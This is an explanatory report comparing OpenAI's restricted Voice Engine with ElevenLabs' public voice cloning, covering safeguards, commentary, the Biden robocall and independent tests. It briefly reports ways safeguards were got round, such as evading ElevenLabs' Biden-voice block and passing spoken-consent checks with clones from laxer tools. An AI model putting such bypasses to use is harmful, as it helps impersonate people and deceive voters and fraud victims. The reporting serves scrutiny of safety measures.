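# OpenAI's withheld Voice Engine and ElevenLabs' commercial voice cloning: two release decisions compared

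## What did OpenAI withhold in March 2024, and what was ElevenLabs selling?

Voice cloning software uses a recording of a person to generate new speech that sounds like them. A user uploads the recording and types a text, and the software returns audio of that voice reading it. People use voice cloning to dub videos and to restore the voices of patients who can no longer speak clearly. They also use it to make politicians and celebrities appear to say things they never said.

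On 29 March 2024 OpenAI presented Voice Engine, a model that can clone a voice from 15 seconds of audio. In its post *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), the company announced a preview but declined to release the technology widely "at this time". Piotr Dabkowski, a former Google engineer, and Mati Staniszewski, a former Palantir strategist, had founded the startup ElevenLabs in 2022. By March 2024 it had offered voice cloning to the public for over a year, and customers needed little more than a payment card to use it.

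ElevenLabs sold self-serve access to its voice cloning, which meant that anyone who signed up and paid could use it without the company's approval. The model itself stayed on ElevenLabs' servers, so this is not a contrast between an open model and a closed one. Customers cannot export the voices they make, according to ElevenLabs' help page *Voice Cloning*. Open-source cloning software, which people can run themselves, already existed. *Artificial intelligence makes voice cloning easy* (Lajka, 2023) describes how the Associated Press used one free online model to imitate the actors Daniel Craig and Jennifer Lawrence in a few minutes. The word "withheld" also needs qualifying, because the public had been hearing speech from Voice Engine for six months when OpenAI announced that it was holding it back.

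### How Voice Engine imitates a speaker

OpenAI described the mechanism on 7 June, ten weeks after the preview, in *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024). Voice Engine is a text-to-speech model that OpenAI trained on recordings paired with their transcripts. The model learned to predict the most probable sounds a speaker will make for a given text, accounting for differences in voice, accent and speaking style. Jeff Harris, who worked on the product at OpenAI, told TechCrunch only that the training data were a mix of licensed and publicly available material.

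The imitation happens later, when a customer supplies a text and a 15-second sample of someone speaking. The model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, a process called diffusion, until the audio comes close to how that person would say the text. Voice Engine does not need fine-tuning, the further training on recordings of one speaker that many earlier systems required, and the request does not change the model. Harris added that the system discards the sample once it has finished. The programmer Willison compared the method to prompt engineering, because the sample steers the model much as a written instruction steers a chatbot.

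Voice Engine had no settings for tone, pitch or cadence, so the clone always spoke in the mood of the sample. If the speaker sounded excited in the sample, so did everything the clone said. The clone also kept the speaker's accent, so a clone of a French speaker spoke English with a French accent.

### The part that OpenAI kept back

OpenAI first developed Voice Engine in late 2022 and tested the prototype internally on public and private voice samples. In the summer of 2023 it began showing the technology to policymakers. Voice Engine was first used in a product in September 2023, when it began to power ChatGPT's Voice Mode with the voices of professional actors whom OpenAI had spent months selecting. In November 2023 OpenAI added the model to its developer interface, which lets programmers send text from their own software and get audio back. Developers could choose among six preset voices,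 and a hired actor had recorded a 15-second sample for each.

A preset voice is also a clone, made with the same model and the same length of sample as a custom voice. OpenAI picks the sample for a preset voice, from an actor who has agreed and been paid, whereas the customer picks the sample for a custom voice and could use anybody's. OpenAI withheld only custom voices. In June 2024 it also restricted the general release of GPT-4o, a newer model that produces audio directly, to preset voices.

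OpenAI had even given a few partners access to custom voices. TechCrunch reported that Spotify had used the model since early September 2023 to dub podcasts by well-known hosts, such as Lex Fridman, into other languages. A handful of other partners joined a private test late that year. Because OpenAI decided case by case who could upload a voice, "gated access" describes this better than "unreleased."

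### A launch that shrank into a preview

OpenAI had planned a larger release. TechCrunch later saw a draft of the announcement, which BGR's *ChatGPT delayed a feature that people shouldn’t be allowed to use anyway* (2025) describes. The draft gave a launch date of 7 March 2024 and called the product Custom Voices, a name OpenAI has since reused for another offering. OpenAI would give access to 100 developers, with a preference for applications that had a "social benefit" or showed "innovative and responsible" uses. It would charge $15 per million characters of text, or $30 for "HD" voices.

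OpenAI's briefing to reporters earlier in March supports the draft. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times gives the same figure from that briefing, as many as 100 developers, through an application process. OpenAI also filed a trademark application on 19 March, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2024). That was twelve days after the missed launch date and ten days before the preview, which suggests that OpenAI had postponed its commercial plans without dropping them.

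On 29 March, OpenAI published a description of Voice Engine and some audio clips, with no sign-up form or price. About 10 developers had access. According to All Global News' *OpenAI Voice Cloning Tool*, a rewrite of a later TechCrunch article, they had worked with OpenAI since late 2023. If that is right, nobody gained access that day.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company scaled back the release after feedback from policymakers, industry experts, educators and creatives. Bloomberg's report does not include their specific objections. Policymakers had known of the technology since the previous summer, so it is unclear which objection was decisive in March, though OpenAI's post mentions the risks of imitated voices in an election year.

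OpenAI's post describes what five of the partners did with the model:

- Age of Learning, an education company, produced voice-overs for children's lessons and spoken replies to students.
- HeyGen, which makes video avatars for businesses, translated speakers into other languages in their own voices.
- Dimagi gave community health workers spoken feedback in their primary languages, including Swahili and Sheng, a mixed language popular in Kenya.
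- Livox, whose app helps people with disabilities to communicate, offered non-verbal users voices that sound less robotic.
- The Norman Prince Neurosciences Institute, part of the Lifespan health system in the United States, restored the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour, from a video that she had recorded for a school project.

The last case shows why the short sample matters. A patient who has already lost fluent speech cannot record half an hour of clean audio, and an old video may be the only recording available. But needing so little audio also means that a voicemail greeting is enough to clone a stranger's voice.

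The partners agreed to obtain explicit and informed consent from the original speaker and to tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. They could not impersonate a person or organisation without consent or legal right, or build tools that let individual users create their own voices. According to TechCrunch, the terms also ruled out the voices of minors, dead people and political figures. OpenAI monitored use and added a watermark to the audio, an inaudible signal that lets software identify it as synthetic. Harris said OpenAI could easily tell which developer had generated a clip. He called the watermark "tamper resistant" but did not promise that it was impossible to get around. OpenAI kept the detector internal, so a journalist with a suspicious recording would have had to ask the company to check it.

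Most of these safeguards are contractual, which is workable when there are ten customers and the company knows them all. For a broad release, OpenAI also wanted two technical safeguards: speaker verification, which checks that the person whose voice is cloned has knowingly taken part, and a no-go voice list, which filters out voices too similar to those of prominent people. In its post, OpenAI presented both as conditions for any broad deployment, by any company, and did not claim that Voice Engine had them. Harris told TechCrunch that OpenAI was testing a version of speaker verification in which users read randomly generated text aloud.

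### What ElevenLabs had on sale

ElevenLabs (2023) announced its public beta, which included a voice-cloning model, on 23 January 2023, fourteen months before OpenAI's preview. The company said the model achieved high similarity from samples as short as five seconds, without fine-tuning, so OpenAI's use of a 15-second sample was not a technical first. Developers had API access to the ElevenLabs tools from the start, and at first anonymous users could clone voices for free, as Lajka reported.

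Abuse appeared after about a week. Vice found clips on the message board 4chan in which a voice like the actor Emma Watson's read from *Mein Kampf* and one like the commentator Ben Shapiro's made racist remarks about a congresswoman. Vice could not prove where the clips came from, but a post that collected many of them also linked to the ElevenLabs beta. The company wrote on Twitter that it was seeing "an increasing number of voice cloning misuse cases". It said it could trace any generated audio to a user. As further safeguards, it suggested requiring payment details or full identification, or checking every cloning request by hand.

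ElevenLabs chose the lightest of the three options. Tech Newsday's *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse* (2023) reported that by 1 February the company had announced that free users could no longer create custom voices, that it would ban accounts reported for harmful content, and that it would launch a detection tool. Requiring a payment card gives the company a name to trace and deters people who want to make a joke for free, but it does not stop a paying customer from uploading someone else's voice. The security firm Recorded Future tried this in the spring. Its report *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Do Crime* (2023) describes analysts uploading voice samples of celebrities, politicians and executives "without issue", although the rules forbade it. The analysts still considered the paywall an improvement, but as a side effect they saw a growing number of offers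 on criminal forums to sell paid ElevenLabs accounts, which would defeat the tracing.

ElevenLabs released its detection tool, the AI Speech Classifier, on 20 June 2023, the same day it announced a $19 million funding round and more than a million registered users (ElevenLabs, 2023). Anyone could upload a clip to learn whether ElevenLabs' models had probably made it. ElevenLabs reported that the tool was over 99% accurate on unmodified audio and over 90% accurate on audio with compression or added reverb, with accuracy falling further as clips were processed more. ElevenLabs was also more open than OpenAI in this respect, since OpenAI kept its detector private. However, the classifier recognises only ElevenLabs' own output, and only the company can identify the account behind a clip.

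Until early 2024, ElevenLabs' rules for cloning public figures' voices were loose. Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024), in *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs ... to ban account*, quoted the company's website as allowing clones of politicians and other public figures if the clips expressed "humor or mockery" and listeners could clearly tell that they were parody. Nobody can check these conditions when a user uploads a sample, because they depend on what the clone will later say. Moderators therefore had to enforce them, and only five of ElevenLabs' 40 staff worked on content moderation.

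The no-go voice list followed in February 2024, after someone used ElevenLabs to fake a robocall from President Biden. ElevenLabs described it as a safeguard against clones of candidates for president or prime minister, at first only in the US and UK. In the same announcement, the company said that robocalls, chatbots and campaigning that impersonated others broke its terms. The announcement did not mention parody, so the older allowance apparently still stood for public figures who were not on the list. ElevenLabs already banned impersonating private people without their consent, as Nover noted in *Hello?*.

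The list was narrow, and by 11 March 2024 the tests in 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed* had shown that users could get around it. It was still more than ElevenLabs' competitors had. Two months later, in the tests for the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024), ElevenLabs was the only tool that recognised and blocked the voices of American and British politicians, though it allowed those of major politicians from the European Union.

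### Whose voice had to be verified

ElevenLabs sold two kinds of voice cloning, and the consent check depended on the kind. Instant Voice Cloning works from a minute or two of audio, while Professional Voice Cloning fine-tunes a model on a much longer recording. In spring 2024, Nover paid $22 for a plan that included Professional Voice Cloning, uploaded 12 minutes of speech and waited about two hours for the result.

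ElevenLabs did not verify speakers for instant cloning. In March 2024, 404 Media described the whole procedure as paying an introductory $1 a month, uploading about a minute of anyone's voice and typing a text. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's findings are consistent with this, since it lists Descript, Invideo AI and Veed, but not ElevenLabs, as the tools that required a spoken statement. ElevenLabs customers were bound by the terms of service and, if they tried to clone one of a few candidates' voices, by the filter.

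Professional cloning has a much stricter rule. As of 2026, ElevenLabs' help pages say that customers may clone only their own voice this way, even if another speaker consents, and *What can I do if I failed to verify my Professional Voice* explains that they must read set lines aloud to prove the voice is theirs. There is less evidence about the rules in March 2024. TechCrunch mentioned at the time that users could "verify" a voice before sharing it on ElevenLabs' marketplace, and Nover, who was cloning his own voice, does not mention a check. Some verification probably existed by then, but its exact form is uncertain.

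Either way, the stricter check applied to the less worrying product. Someone who wants to impersonate a stranger rarely has half an hour of clean audio and doesn't need audiobook quality. The instant clone suits them better, and it is also the product that most resembles Voice Engine.

TechCrunch calculated that OpenAI's draft rate came to less than $1 per hour of speech. It put ElevenLabs' price at $11 a month for 100,000 characters, or nearly two hours of speech, which is about seven times as much per character. OpenAI's preview partners may have paid nothing, since Livox's chief executive told TechCrunch a year later that OpenAI had never charged Livox.

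| On 29 March 2024 | OpenAI: custom voices with Voice Engine | ElevenLabs: voice cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Who could use it | About 10 developers whom OpenAI had chosen | Anyone who signed up and paid |
| Price | None published; $15 per million characters in the draft | From $1 a month (introductory); $11 a month for 100,000 characters |
| Consent check | Partners had to obtain the speaker's explicit consent; a read-aloud test was in trial | Instant: none beyond the terms of service. Professional: probably a check of the user's own voice |
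| Blocked voices | Terms excluded minors, dead people and political figures; no filter announced | Filter for US and UK candidates for president or prime minister; parody of other public figures apparently allowed |
| Tracing | Inaudible watermark that identified the developer; detector kept private | Company could trace audio to an account; public classifier for ElevenLabs audio |

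## What reasons did each company give, and how did commentators judge them?

OpenAI and ElevenLabs both said that voice cloning could give people back a lost voice, and both expected some users to abuse it. Both signed the Tech Accord on Election Safety, which ElevenLabs describes as a joint effort by technology companies to protect elections from AI misuse. But they disagreed about which safeguards a company needed before selling voice cloning to the public.

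### OpenAI's case for waiting

In its March 2024 post, OpenAI argued that speech resembling a real person's voice carries serious risks, which are more pressing in an election year. It also argued that society needs time to adapt, because many people and institutions still accept a familiar voice as proof of who is speaking. OpenAI therefore chose to show the technology first and decide later, after small tests and public discussion, "whether and how to deploy this technology at scale".

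OpenAI never stated the last premise quite so plainly. It comes out in four steps that the company urged on the rest of the world:

- Phase out voice-based authentication, in which a bank's software lets callers into an account because it recognises their voices.
- Explore policies to protect people's voices from misuse by AI.
- Teach the public what AI can and cannot do, including that it can produce deceptive content.
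- Speed up work on techniques for tracking where audio and video come from.

The request that banks stop relying on voice checks is the most practical. A thief can get past a voice check with a good clone made with any company's software, so banks that relied on these checks were at risk whether or not OpenAI released Voice Engine.

OpenAI set no target for any of the four, though. It did not say how many banks would have to drop voice authentication, or how much the public would have to learn, before it considered society ready. That reasoning can justify a six-month delay or a permanent one, and OpenAI kept both possibilities open, saying it wanted people to understand the technology "whether we ultimately deploy it widely ourselves or not".

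The election may well explain why OpenAI held back Voice Engine in March 2024, but it cannot explain why the restriction continued into 2025. OpenAI left elections out when it repeated its four requests in June 2024, five months before the American vote, and it kept custom voices restricted after the vote. Chris Smith, a writer at BGR, suggested in May 2025 that the company may have wanted to avoid controversy in an election year, but he added that "elections will keep coming".

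OpenAI was more concrete about what a seller should do. It wanted any broad deployment to include both speaker verification and a no-go voice list. Speaker verification protects everyone, famous or not, as long as users cannot fool it. If they can, the list still stops them from imitating prominent people such as presidents, but it doesn't protect anyone else.

ElevenLabs was already using a version of each. Its no-go voice list had covered some American and British candidates since February. It also checked some speakers, though not for instant clones. In *ElevenLabs Is Building an Army of Voice Clones*, an article for The Atlantic, Warzel (2024) recounted having to read several phrases aloud within a time limit before the company would clone his voice.

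The companies disagreed partly about whether these safeguards were ready and who should go without the product until they were. OpenAI wanted both safeguards in place before a broad release, while ElevenLabs sold voice cloning first and added protections as abuse appeared.

There was evidence for OpenAI's doubts. In May 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate reported that its researchers had got around the spoken-statement checks of three other cloning tools in most of their tests. Parmy Olson's Bloomberg Opinion column *OpenAI Can Clone Voices. That Doesn’t Mean It Should* described how Olga Loiek, a Ukrainian YouTube influencer, had found hundreds of videos on a Chinese social media app that used her body and voice without her consent. One carried the watermark of HeyGen, an OpenAI preview partner that said it required consent. Olson did not claim that Voice Engine had produced the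 voice, but a partner's failure to obtain consent is still relevant because OpenAI relied on its partners to do so.

Olson also objected to the no-go voice list. She expected voice cloning to hurt ordinary people more than celebrities, and pointed out that most victims of deepfake pornography had been ordinary young women. This is a good argument against relying on the list alone, but OpenAI did not propose to do that.

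### ElevenLabs' case for selling

According to Wanat (2024), in *ElevenLabs’ Mati Staniszewski on tackling deepfakes, working with Disney and raising $101m*, Staniszewski and Dabkowski began with a complaint about Polish television, where a single male voice reads all the parts of a foreign film over the original soundtrack. The founders wanted to dub films into every language in the actors' own voices. Preset voices cannot do that, so cloning was part of the plan from the start.

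They also talked about audiobooks, which self-published authors could produce in seconds, and about people who had lost their speech. Staniszewski told Wanat about a lawyer who had lost her voice to cancer and used ElevenLabs' technology to argue her cases in court again. He made much the same case in 2026 in Al Jazeera's *ElevenLabs CEO says voice AI will change everything. Can it be controlled?*, where he discussed dubbing, education and help for people who can no longer speak.

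OpenAI had chosen examples very similar to ElevenLabs' for its preview, but far fewer people could benefit from its model. OpenAI's post describes how cloning helped a few people but does not discuss what everyone else lost by not having access to it. That loss is the strongest part of ElevenLabs' case.

To deal with misuse, ElevenLabs relied on holding users accountable. Staniszewski defended this approach at a Fortune conference in London on 15 April 2024, just over two weeks after OpenAI's preview. He said ElevenLabs could trace everything its customers generated to a specific account (Sloan, 2024, *AI platforms are grappling with a flood of user-generated content*). In ElevenLabs' undated post *In focus*, the employee who oversees AI safety adds that automated systems scan for and block inappropriate content and that human moderators review what the systems flag. Dabkowski said in TIME's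 *Piotr Dabkowski* that, because of the tracing and the credit card, cloning a voice with ElevenLabs is "like using a gun that is connected to the internet".

The comparison is less reassuring than he intended, because a gun connected to the internet can still shoot someone. Tracing helps only after someone has reported the clip, and a fraudster with a bought account can evade it. Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, had already told Lajka in February 2023 that the ability to track creators would not mitigate the harm.

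Moderation can at least stop a clip before anyone hears it. In a 2025 interview, Staniszewski said that the company moderated both texts and voices, and looked for fraud, scams and risks to children. ElevenLabs now describes its safeguards as overlapping layers, so that a user who evades one still faces the others. But the wording of a scam may not be suspicious. A grandson's request for money reads the same whether he or an impostor wrote it, and the company has little evidence of fraud unless it knows whose voice it is.

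Staniszewski's fellow speaker in London, Victor Riparbelli, runs Synthesia, which generates videos of people speaking. He said that Synthesia's users had to verify their identity and give consent before creating videos, so nobody could clone a person from a YouTube clip. This was a chief executive's account of his own product, but if it was accurate, ElevenLabs could have sold voice cloning and required consent first, instead of refusing customers or trusting them.

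Staniszewski also wanted to watermark genuine recordings as well as AI content. Someone had recently circulated a fake clip of London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, and Staniszewski said listeners should be able to confirm when a message really came from Khan. This could work for a mayor with a press office, but it would be harder for a parent calling from a borrowed phone.

Staniszewski did not expect any of this to end misuse. He told Warzel that it would be "a cat-and-mouse game" and that companies had to prepare the public for the technology. OpenAI also wanted the public to learn about synthetic voices, but it gave the public's lack of preparation as a reason to wait, while Staniszewski was preparing people for a product already on sale. Warzel agreed that warnings were needed but found the answer dispiriting. He compared teaching media literacy against so many deepfakes to bringing a musket to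 a modern war.

ElevenLabs also had a commercial reason to hurry. Staniszewski told Warzel that the company would struggle to compete if it did not get ahead of its larger rivals within two or three years. By July 2024 he had told Wanat that OpenAI was the largest potential competitor, especially for customers who cared most about price. OpenAI could delay custom voices and keep selling its chatbot, but ElevenLabs sold little besides audio. Staniszewski later said that its split between individual and enterprise customers was about 90 to 10 at the beginning of 2024. If it had accepted only a few approved partners, as OpenAI did, it would have turned away most of its customers. This explains the decision but gives outsiders no reason to approve of it.

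Staniszewski's answer to the charge that competition encourages recklessness was that governments should create a level playing field, so that firms with no controls would not gain an advantage. In *An update on our preparation for elections*, ElevenLabs also announced its support for the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, an American bill aimed at people who use AI in campaign ads to deceive voters. The bill fit the company's position, since it had always argued for punishing those who misuse a voice.

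### What did OpenAI's restraint prevent?

The main objection to withholding Voice Engine concerns marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools already allow. On the day of the preview, Associated Press' *OpenAI holds back public release of tech that can clone someone's voice* (2024) noted that a number of startups already sold voice cloning, some of them to the general public. *Voice Clones Go Viral* had earlier listed four companies with free services: ElevenLabs, Resemble AI, Respeecher and Play.ht. People could also run free models on their own computers. If a scammer could already choose from these tools, one more would add little harm, and withholding it would only have kept its benefits from patients and translators.

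ElevenLabs' founders defended their product with the same reasoning. Staniszewski told Wanat that cloning was possible with open-source models and with commercial ones from countries that did not care about the rules. Dabkowski told TIME that open-source audio tools worried him more than his company's.

However, a tool can add risk even if others like it exist, because quality, price and ease of use all affect how many people misuse it. In 2023 Recorded Future concluded that services such as ElevenLabs had lowered the barrier for inexperienced criminals. Warzel thought ElevenLabs' voices sounded better than those of any other widely available software. The existence of free models is a weak defence for the founders, because few people would have paid for ElevenLabs if those models had been as good and as easy to use. If they were worse, ElevenLabs gave impostors something new.

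Smith made a similar argument about OpenAI in BGR. He accepted that criminals were already cloning the voices of celebrities and of victims' relatives without Voice Engine. But he thought releasing it would make misuse even easier, because it would be very cheap and ordinary ChatGPT users would play with it. As evidence, he cited the deepfake images users made after ChatGPT gained a new image generator. The low price in OpenAI's draft announcement supports his claim that the tool would be cheap.

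The argument is plausible, but Smith was imagining a cloning feature for all ChatGPT users, which OpenAI had not planned. The draft from March 2024 would have admitted only developers whom OpenAI had selected. The smaller preview probably prevented little misuse compared with that plan, but it may have prevented a great deal compared with a ChatGPT feature. Nobody has measured either effect. The rise in voice scams that Smith mentioned is not such a measure, because it shows only that criminals could run these scams without OpenAI's tool.

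Marietje Schaake, a Stanford policy fellow and former member of the European Parliament, also expected some company to make such a tool widely available sooner or later. In *OpenAI is risk-testing Voice Engine, but the risks are clear*, a video for GZERO, she recalled reading a paragraph aloud at a small meeting about a year earlier and soon hearing her own voice say things she had never said. She did not believe OpenAI needed a limited test to discover the risks, because robocalls and fake kidnapping-style pleas for money had already made them obvious.

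Yet she wanted independent assessment of these tools and the same rules for cautious and fast-moving companies, and did not conclude that OpenAI might as well release Voice Engine. If one company's restraint achieves little because its rivals keep selling, that supports regulating the rivals at least as much as abandoning the restraint.

### Was OpenAI's caution sincere, and was ElevenLabs reckless?

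Some commentators straightforwardly defended OpenAI. Andrew Grotto, a Stanford fellow who had directed cybersecurity policy in the Obama and Trump administrations, said that the company was "doing the right thing" by waiting for more guardrails. Willison called it "understandably cautious". Grotto's comment appeared in *AI experts weigh the opportunities & risks of OpenAI’s Voice Engine* (Wright, 2024), which wrongly said that ElevenLabs' platform could not recreate a real person's voice. The error was Wright's, not Grotto's, but it obscured the marginal-risk objection, since withholding a capability is much easier to defend when no competitor sells it.

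Olson was more suspicious, asking whether OpenAI was using caution "as a form of PR". She recalled its handling of GPT-2, a language model it only partly released in February 2019 because of fears about spam. That November OpenAI published the complete version, explaining that it had found no convincing signs of abuse. In between, Olson noted, OpenAI had become a for-profit company and taken a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. She told readers not to be surprised if OpenAI released Voice Engine later in 2024.

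More than a year after previewing Voice Engine, OpenAI was still limiting custom voices to a short list of partners. That counts against the idea that its caution was only a prelude to a launch. Publicity could still have been a motive, since OpenAI got attention for the technology and credit for restraint on the same day. The Associated Press pointed out that OpenAI had also announced its video generator, Sora, without releasing it widely.

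Olson argued that OpenAI should have been stricter and stayed out of voice cloning altogether, partly because several of the beneficial uses it cited did not require copying anyone's voice. A person who has never spoken needs a pleasant synthetic voice, which a preset could provide. She was right about such users, but her argument fails for the young patient whose own voice doctors restored from an old video.

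GZERO Media's *That robot sounds just like you* interpreted the announcement more kindly, as "less like a product launch and more like a warning shot". It gave a reason to take the warning seriously: at the time, fake images often had extra fingers and fake videos had glitches, but listeners had no comparable clue that a voice was fake. OpenAI similarly wrote in June that the preview aimed to raise awareness. The earlier draft announced a product, which suggests that the warning became the purpose rather late.

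Commentators were harsher on ElevenLabs. Farid told Warzel that the company had been "reckless" in how it deployed the technology and could have released it much more safely, although he thought that doing so would have served the company less well. He dismissed its safeguards as an attempt to add safety after the harm. His criticism best fits the first days of the beta. ElevenLabs had done more by spring 2024, but in the main cases its safeguards still came after a scandal.

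Farid went further and took the company's inability to control abuse as proof that voice cloning does more harm than good. It doesn't prove that, because some users will abuse almost any tool. To show a net harm, he would also have to weigh the benefits to patients, film-makers and everyone else who used it properly.

Warzel wrote that Meta and OpenAI had built voice tools but declined to make them broadly available because they were not yet sure how to do so responsibly, while ElevenLabs, as a startup, did not have "the luxury of time". His conversations with Staniszewski convinced him that ElevenLabs' people meant no harm, but he doubted that good intentions mattered much in an industry where everyone was racing to build tools with similar dangers. On this view, the companies' market positions explain their different decisions better than their characters do. That seems largely right, but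 it understates ElevenLabs' responsibility on one point, because competition gave the company a reason to sell quickly but did not force it to offer free cloning to anonymous users.

Independent defenders of ElevenLabs' decision are hard to find. The Center for Countering Digital Hate came closest to praise when it credited the company for blocking politicians' voices, but the same report judged every tool's safeguards insufficient or nonexistent. Customers who benefited from cloning may have approved of the decision, but their stories mostly reached the public through the company.

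ElevenLabs has used OpenAI's restraint as a selling point. On a page comparing the two companies' speech products, which was online in March 2026, ElevenLabs tells developers that Voice Engine "effectively does not exist for the vast majority of users" and offers its own cloning to everyone from $5 a month. It concedes that OpenAI's ordinary text-to-speech is about twelve times cheaper, so cloning is one of its main arguments for the higher price. ElevenLabs presents Voice Engine's absence as a missing feature and does not mention OpenAI's concerns about misuse or the need for a speaker's consent. It also advertises "Professional Voice Cloning" from 30 seconds of audio, although the professional product needs a much longer recording.

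## What do misuse cases and tests show about the two choices?

In January 2024, a political consultant paid for a fake of President Biden's voice made with ElevenLabs. Two months later, OpenAI held back custom voices, citing the risks of an election year. Investigators later reconstructed the Biden episode almost hour by hour.

### The Biden robocall

On Sunday 21 January, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like Biden's voice. The call used one of his favourite phrases, "what a bunch of malarkey", and told Democrats that "it's important that you save your vote for the November election". The advice was false because people who vote in a primary can still vote in the general election.

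The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, describes how the call was made. Steve Kramer, a consultant who said he had worked on campaigns in 38 states, wrote the script and, at 8:57 on the Saturday morning, emailed it to a street magician he knew. The magician generated the audio with ElevenLabs' software and returned two versions at 10:13. Kramer's father paid the magician $150. A calling company then played the recording to a list of likely Democratic voters, and by 7:12 on Sunday evening it had placed 9,581 calls.

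Kramer also falsified the caller ID so that voters saw a number belonging to the household of a former state Democratic chair, who was leading a write-in campaign for Biden. Kramer told investigators that people in New Hampshire were more likely to answer a local number. His client was Dean Phillips, a congressman running against Biden, but the law firm Perkins Coie notes that Kramer admitted acting without Phillips's knowledge.

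OpenAI's restrictions would have stopped the cloning of Biden's voice before anyone had to detect it. Its terms excluded political figures, and the street magician who made the clone was unlikely to be among its ten or so partners. At ElevenLabs he needed only a payment card, because the company did not yet filter candidates' voices. It would also have been difficult to catch the misuse by moderating the text, because the script never named Biden and much of it was ordinary campaign language.

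### How analysts traced the call to ElevenLabs

Bloomberg obtained a recording from the state attorney general the next day and ran it through ElevenLabs' public classifier. Murphy and colleagues reported that the tool gave a 2% likelihood that the audio was synthetic or came from ElevenLabs. Other detectors recognised the audio as a deepfake but could not identify the software used to make it.

Pindrop, a company that detects voice fraud, had more success. Its researchers removed background noise and silence and cut the recording into 155 quarter-second segments. They then compared the audio with samples from more than 100 text-to-speech systems and concluded that it almost certainly came from ElevenLabs. When Bloomberg ran Pindrop's cleaned recording through ElevenLabs' classifier, it returned an 84% match.

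ElevenLabs had reported that its classifier was accurate on compressed audio, but a moderator in its support channel said the classifier could not detect the company's own audio without the raw file. People who answer a robocall don't have that file and have, at best, a recording of the call.

ElevenLabs traced the fake to its creator and suspended the account within the week, according to a person familiar with the matter. This showed that the company could link audio to a user, as it had promised. But Pindrop, an outside firm, had done the harder work of identifying ElevenLabs' software as the likely source, and ElevenLabs learned of those findings only after the calls had gone out.

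### What happened to Kramer

ElevenLabs' reliance on accountability works only if someone also punishes the users whom it identifies, and the courts and regulators did so unevenly.

On 8 February 2024 the FCC confirmed that existing restrictions on calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" cover AI-generated voices. In September it fined Kramer $6 million for the falsified caller ID. That offence does not depend on a call's content, so he could have committed it with a human impressionist. The FCC also fined a telecom company that transmitted the calls.

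In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer on all charges, even though he had admitted creating the calls (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025). He had been charged with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate (Ramer, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*).

Kramer lost a separate federal civil suit. The League of Women Voters, one of the plaintiffs, announced that the court had ruled against him on all four claims, including one under the Voting Rights Act. The court awarded damages to three voters and permanently barred him from making similar robocalls nationwide. It ruled by default because Kramer never appeared, so it did not test any defence. The plaintiffs also sued three companies involved in transmitting the calls, but not ElevenLabs.

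A $6 million fine could well deter the next consultant. But prosecutors could not convict Kramer even though investigators had his emails, the payment record and his own admission, and few voice fraud cases will have evidence that good.

### Tests of the safeguards

ElevenLabs introduced its no-go voice list after the robocall. In May 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested ElevenLabs and five competitors, which were the six most visited cloning tools open to the public. The researchers took voice samples of eight politicians from online videos and tried to clone each voice saying five false statements, such as a confession of election fraud or an appeal not to vote. This made 40 runs per tool, or 240 in all. A run counted as a safety failure if it produced a convincing clip in a recognisable voice, which happened in 193 runs, or 80%.

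| Tool | Convincing fakes | Blocked | Unconvincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlayHT | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Speechify | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Invideo AI | 38 | 0 | 2 |
| Descript | 34 | 0 | 6 |
| Veed | 27 | 0 | 13 |
| ElevenLabs | 14 | 25 | 1 |

ElevenLabs accounted for all 25 blocked runs, but these involved only five voices, those of Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Donald Trump, Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer, with five statements each. ElevenLabs produced convincing fakes in 14 of 15 runs for the three politicians from the European Union, Emmanuel Macron, Ursula von der Leyen and Thierry Breton.

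Its overall failure rate of 35% therefore depends heavily on whom the researchers chose to imitate. If they had chosen eight politicians from the EU, ElevenLabs would probably have done about as badly as PlayHT. The omission was also badly timed, because the European Parliament elections were a week away. In *It’s quick and easy to clone famous politicians’ voices, despite safeguards* (Huo, 2024), ElevenLabs said that it blocked public figures "at high risk of misuse" and recognised that there was more to do.

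Reporters at 404 Media had found in March that users could evade the block on Biden's voice. The Center's results are still good evidence that the filter stopped straightforward attempts, which none of the other five tools did.

Descript, Invideo AI and Veed required a sample of the speaker reading a specific statement. In most runs, the researchers passed this check with clones made using less strict tools. Callum Hood, the Center's head of research, told Huo that when some tools are vulnerable, all of them become more vulnerable. This is also a problem for OpenAI, because speaker verification was one of its two conditions for a broad release. OpenAI was trying randomly generated text, which an impostor cannot prepare in advance, but no outside test has shown whether that would have been enough.

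The politicians in the Center's test were among the best-known people in the world. In 2025 Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, examined how voice cloning companies protect everyone else. It assessed ElevenLabs, Descript, PlayHT and Speechify, which the Center had also tested, along with Lovo and Resemble AI. According to IT Brew (2025), investigators tried to clone a Consumer Reports employee's voice from existing audio. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo asked them only to tick a box confirming that they had the legal right to clone the voice, or to make a similar declaration. Descript asked for a recorded consent statement, but Consumer Reports said users could easily bypass this.

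Consumer Reports' summary, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, concludes that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. Using one employee's voice is a minor weakness because the investigators wanted to know whether any check existed.

ElevenLabs did best in the first test but was in the weaker group in the second. The results are consistent because its filter protected a list of famous people, while for anyone else's voice the user only had to tick a box. Olson saw this weakness in no-go lists. Consumer Reports asked companies for a technical way to confirm the speaker's consent, as OpenAI had done a year earlier.

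In response, ElevenLabs pointed to safeguards it already used, according to Biometric Update, including a no-go list that by then covered hundreds of public figures and a "voice CAPTCHA", which compares the uploaded sample with a live recording of the user. The company evidently did not apply the voice CAPTCHA to every instant clone, since the investigators only had to tick a box.

### Voice fakes in the 2024 elections and after

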